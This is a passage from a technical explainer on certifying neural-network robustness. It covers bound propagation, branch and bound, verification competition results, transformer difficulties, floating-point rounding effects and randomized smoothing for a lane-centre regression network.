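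Memory can become the limit before running time does. If a layer has 40,960 neurons, as many as the lane-centre image has pixels, the full matrix of coefficients linking it to the input has 1.7 billion entries. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these take 6.7 gigabytes for each of the lower and upper bounds. In a convolutional layer most of the entries are zero, because each neuron depends only on a small patch of the image. After three convolutions with 3 × 3 filters, the patch measures 7 × 7 pixels. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) keeps the linear bounds in convolutional form and reports speed-ups of up to 17 times over Fast-Lin and 11 times over CROWN. This saving ends at the first fully connected layer, where every neuron depends on the whole image.

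### Why exact ranges are hard

Boopathy and colleagues cite a proof that finding the smallest perturbation that changes a ReLU classifier's prediction is NP-complete, so no fast algorithm for it is known.

This also applies to regression. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that encodes logical formulas as ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and a similar construction works with a single numerical output. Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" is false only at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0. Among inputs of zeros and ones, the neuron max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃) returns 1 for this combination and 0 for all others. Two more neurons per variable compute max(0, xᵢ) − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1), which is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. The output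 is 1 minus the sum of these terms over all clauses and variables, so its maximum is 1 exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. A fast method for computing the exact maximum output of every regression network would therefore also quickly determine whether any such formula can be satisfied.

### Splitting a ReLU into two cases

Branch and bound is the usual way to get exact results. The verifier picks an unstable ReLU and considers two cases, one where it is active and one where it is inactive. Each case has one fewer unstable ReLU, so its bounds are usually tighter. If a case's interval still extends beyond the tolerance, the verifier splits it again.

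In the example network at ε = 1, CROWN gave [0, 12], while the exact range is [2, 12]. The first layer's unstable ReLU has the pre-activation x₁ − x₂. If it is active, the output is 4x₁ − 2x₂. If it is inactive, the output and both second-layer pre-activations equal x₁ + x₂. Every other ReLU is stable in both cases.

Over the whole input box, however, these two functions have the ranges [0, 12] and [1, 5], so the split alone gains nothing. The bound also has to use the condition that defines the case. In the active case x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, so subtracting any non-negative multiple β of it can only lower the output:

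4x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 4x₁ − 2x₂ − β(x₁ − x₂).

With β = 2 the right-hand side is 2x₁, which is at least 2. In the inactive case, subtracting x₂ − x₁ from x₁ + x₂ also leaves 2x₁. The two cases together therefore give the exact lower end. The β-CROWN method includes such multipliers in the backward substitution and can choose them, along with the slopes α, by gradient ascent.

With m unstable ReLUs there are up to 2ᵐ cases, which is about a million for m = 20 and more than 10³⁰ for m = 100. Many of these never have to be checked, because some combinations contradict each other and a case needs no further splitting once its interval lies within the tolerance. Having few inputs also reduces the number of cases. With two inputs, the boundaries of m ReLUs in the first layer are m lines, which cut the plane into at most 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 pieces, or 5,051 for m = 100. Verifiers can also split the input box,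 which works well for a handful of inputs but not for thousands of pixels.

### How ε and depth raise the number of cases

A ReLU is unstable when the radius of its pre-activation interval exceeds the distance from the interval's centre to zero. The random-weight calculation used earlier for the looseness of intervals also gives a rough count of unstable ReLUs. Let s be the root mean square of the input values, and let every layer have 100 neurons. In the first layer, the radius is about √(200/π) · ε/s, or 8ε/s, standard deviations of the pre-activations. Each further ReLU layer multiplies this by about √(100/π), or 5.6. The table gives the resulting share of neurons that interval propagation leaves unstable.

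| ε/s | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.6% | 3.6% | 20% | 85% |
| 0.002 | 1.3% | 7.2% | 39% | over 99% |

The first three layers together have about 24 unstable neurons at the smaller ε and 47 at the larger one. Doubling ε therefore raises the upper limit on the number of cases from about 17 million to about 140 trillion. The fourth layer adds at least 85 more unstable neurons at either ε.

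With exact ranges, the share would stay near its first-layer value at every depth, and m would grow only in proportion to the number of neurons. Loose bounds therefore cause most of the growth from left to right in the table, so tightening the hidden ranges before splitting can save far more computation than it requires.

Verification time also depends on how the network was trained. Ladner and colleagues tested classifiers trained for certified robustness, each on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At ε = 2/255, the verifier timed out on 6.6 per cent of the images for one network and on 14.3 per cent for a wider version of it. At ε = 8/255, both figures were about 1.3 per cent. The networks tested at the larger ε had been trained for it, and such training tends to leave many neurons inactive throughout the box, although a larger ε makes more neurons of a given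 network unstable.

### What a hidden-layer start saves

Applying the perturbation at layer fc40 of the lane-centre network removes most of this work. If fc40 has 40 neurons, as assumed earlier, the perturbation covers 40 features instead of 40,960 pixels, which is 1,024 times fewer. Backward substitution stops at fc40, so its coefficient matrices have only 40 columns there, and the convolutions contribute no unstable ReLUs. If a single hidden layer of ten neurons followed fc40, an exact verifier would have to check at most 2^10 = 1,024 cases.

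Extending the guarantee to images brings back the computation that the cut avoided, because converting κ into ε requires bounds on the prefix. With 40 features, this takes 80 bounds (a lower and an upper bound for each feature), and each involves all the convolutions. Bounding the output directly from the pixels takes only two such bounds, on a slightly larger network. For CROWN, the difference is modest because most of the computation goes into the hidden ranges, which all 80 bounds share. Branch and bound runs a separate search for each bound, so the conversion could easily take longer than verifying the complete network. The cut saves more computation when the work on the prefix can be reused for many images, as with a Lipschitz constant computed once.

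### Results from the verification competitions

The annual competition VNN-COMP shows what current verification tools can handle. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 11 teams, 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits in a benchmark normally total at most six hours. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

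The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds, optimised slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94 per cent. A deliberately simple entry, which ran an attack and then CROWN with optimised slopes without splitting cases, solved 1,551. Most of the gap was in proofs, where the simple entry completed 544 and α,β-CROWN completed 1,982. Some benchmarks exaggerate this gap because their proposers had removed every instance that plain CROWN could prove.

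Four of the benchmarks involve regression outputs. The time limits below are averages, calculated from the total for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | What the network predicts | Parameters | Varying inputs | Instances | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL | Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 6 min |
| cGAN | Distance to a vehicle in a generated image | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 17 min |
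| NN4Sys | Quantities used in databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 2 min |
| ml4acopf | Operating points of a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 10 min |

Seven tools solved all 62 Collins instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. This is encouraging for regression in aviation, but the benchmark's robustness properties vary only 2 to 16 of the inputs, by 5 to 40 per cent. An input box that lets every input vary would usually leave many more ReLUs unstable.

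The cGAN benchmark comes closest to the task of estimating the distance to the vehicle in front. One part of the network generates an image from a chosen distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and another predicts the distance from that image. The prediction has to stay in a range slightly wider than the range of chosen distances. The two best tools solved 20 of the 21 instances, proving the property for 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. A verifier can handle tens of millions of parameters when there are only five inputs, but the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce.

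The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The winner solved only 38 of the 60 instances in a benchmark drawn from the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet classifiers trained for certified robustness. The organisers had chosen at least half of these instances from those that took over 100 seconds or timed out. The networks in ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance benchmark, each have 300 neurons and five inputs, and three tools solved all 186 of its instances within time limits of about two minutes.

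### Transformers and normalisation layers

Batch normalisation causes no difficulty because, after training, it only scales and shifts each activation by fixed numbers, so a verifier can treat it like any other affine step. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, divides the activations by their current standard deviation, which changes with the perturbation and links all the neurons of the layer.

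Attention, the operation by which a transformer weighs the parts of its input against each other, adds two further problems. First, it multiplies perturbed quantities together, and interval propagation treats the factors as independent. If q lies in [−1, 1], then q · q lies in [0, 1], but interval propagation returns [−1, 1]. Second, attention weights always add up to 1, but bounding each weight separately loses this constraint. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three weights in the ranges [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The intervals alone allow the first two weights to be equal, but the three lower ends already add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

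The competition's dedicated transformer benchmark is correspondingly small, with two image classifiers that have two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. They use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. Some cGAN networks also contain a vision transformer, again with only five varying inputs.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues go further with sets that preserve both products and the sum of the weights. They apply them to pretrained language models, mainly to prove which word an attention head weighs most heavily. On GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, one sample took about 2,700 seconds. The method certified 41.1 per cent of the cases, while 90.9 per cent survived a search for counterexamples. The results beyond the first layer also depend on an estimate of the linearisation error, which the method obtains by sampling and multiplies by a safety factor of 1.5 or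 2. The paper calls its certificates sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a sampled estimate can miss the worst point, so these results are weaker than the proofs described so far. (A bound without sampling exists as a fallback.)

Lipschitz constants are of little help for such networks. Gu, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026) note in *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* that standard attention has no finite constant over all inputs, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the activations. Layer normalisation has a finite constant because it adds a small number to the variance before dividing. With the common value 10⁻⁵, that constant is 1/√10⁻⁵, or about 316, before any learned scaling, and the constants of two such layers multiply to 100,000.

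### When the executed network rounds

These methods all normally assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their calculations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that rounding can invalidate a certificate even when the certifier's code has been formally proved correct. The certifier accepts a classification when the winning class leads by more than a Lipschitz constant times ε. That constant holds for every input, so it usually overestimates the network's sensitivity, but this slack does not always absorb rounding errors.

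The slack in the bound doesn't always cover the rounding error. Murray looked for pairs of points at most ε apart where the certifier approves the first point but the network, when run, puts the second in another class. By searching along lines between differently classified images, Murray found such pairs for classifiers of digits, clothing and small photographs. The second point in each pair lies almost exactly on the decision boundary. The slack shrinks as ε shrinks, but the rounding error does not.

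In the usual 32-bit format, the values of ε were far too small to matter in practice. They were larger in the 16-bit formats float16 and bfloat16, where Murray considers some of them meaningful, and much smaller but still nonzero in 64-bit arithmetic.

The counterexamples concern classifiers, but a regression certificate has the same weakness at the edge of its tolerance. It needs a safety margin ρ that bounds the total rounding error. For 32-bit numbers ρ is usually negligible, but bfloat16 can represent only every fourth whole number around 640, the middle of a 1,280-pixel image. Storing the lane centre in this format can shift it by 2 pixels, a fifth of the 10-pixel tolerance. Calculations inside the network add further rounding errors. For a sum of 1,000 products, the standard worst-case error is 0.006 per cent of the sum of their absolute values in 32-bit arithmetic and 49 per cent in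 float16. Actual errors are mostly far smaller, but a proof has to allow for the worst case.

Murray derives such a correction for fully connected ReLU networks and a check that no number overflows. He finds that certification remains practical with the correction. For a test set evaluated before deployment, running the model in higher precision reduces the margin needed for the correction.

Rounding also complicates the comparison of tools. The organisers of VNN-COMP told participants in 2025 that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. The 2026 rules therefore specify a reference program for running the network and require a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample doesn't refute another tool's proof. Programming errors are a larger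 concern for some tools. The fourth-placed tool had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids propagation altogether. It runs the network many times on noisy copies of the input and needs no access to the weights, so neither the architecture nor the number of unstable ReLUs matters. Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, give a guarantee of this kind for regression. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every input coordinate, and suppose that the output then falls within the tolerance with a probability of at least p. For any additional perturbation of Euclidean length up to

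σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P)),

the output on the noisy input still falls within the tolerance with a probability of at least P. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With p = 0.993 and P = 0.9, the radius is about 1.18σ.

This is weaker than a certificate from an output interval, because it allows the output to leave the tolerance in one run out of ten. The value of p is also subject to error because it is estimated from a sample. If all of 1,000 noisy runs stay within the tolerance, then p ≥ 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence. With 100,000 successful runs, the lower bound rises to 0.99993 and the radius to 2.53σ, so a hundred times the computation roughly doubles the radius.

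A prediction from a single noisy run is also rather unreliable, so a system would combine several runs. A plain average is risky because one extreme output can move it by any amount. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues instead sort the outputs, discard a fraction α at each end and average the rest. If at most αn of the n outputs lie outside the tolerance, trimming removes all of them, and the average of the remaining outputs must lie within the tolerance.

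Their example uses 50 runs, each with a 90 per cent chance of an acceptable output. Discarding the highest and lowest fifths of the outputs before averaging raises the probability of an acceptable average to 99 per cent. Without trimming, the same argument works only if all 50 outputs are acceptable, which has a probability of 0.5 per cent. For p = 0.993 and a required P of 0.99, trimming increases the certified radius from 0.14σ to 1.18σ. The guarantee applies to the trimmed average, so the deployed system has to return that average. At ten images per second, it would run the network 500 times per second.

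The method was tested on networks that work out a camera's position from an image, which are larger than most verifiers can handle. Its main limitation is that it certifies a Euclidean ball of perturbations. As with Euclidean Lipschitz constants, covering a box means dividing the radius by √d, which is about 202 for the lane-centre images. With σ = 0.1 on those images' brightness scale of −1 to 1, a radius of 1.18σ covers a change of only about 0.0006 in every pixel, less than a tenth of one of the 255 brightness steps.

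Adding the noise at fc40 would reduce the divisor to about 6.3 if the layer has 40 neurons, and each run would involve only the suffix. But the resulting probabilistic guarantee would hold for κ, not ε.
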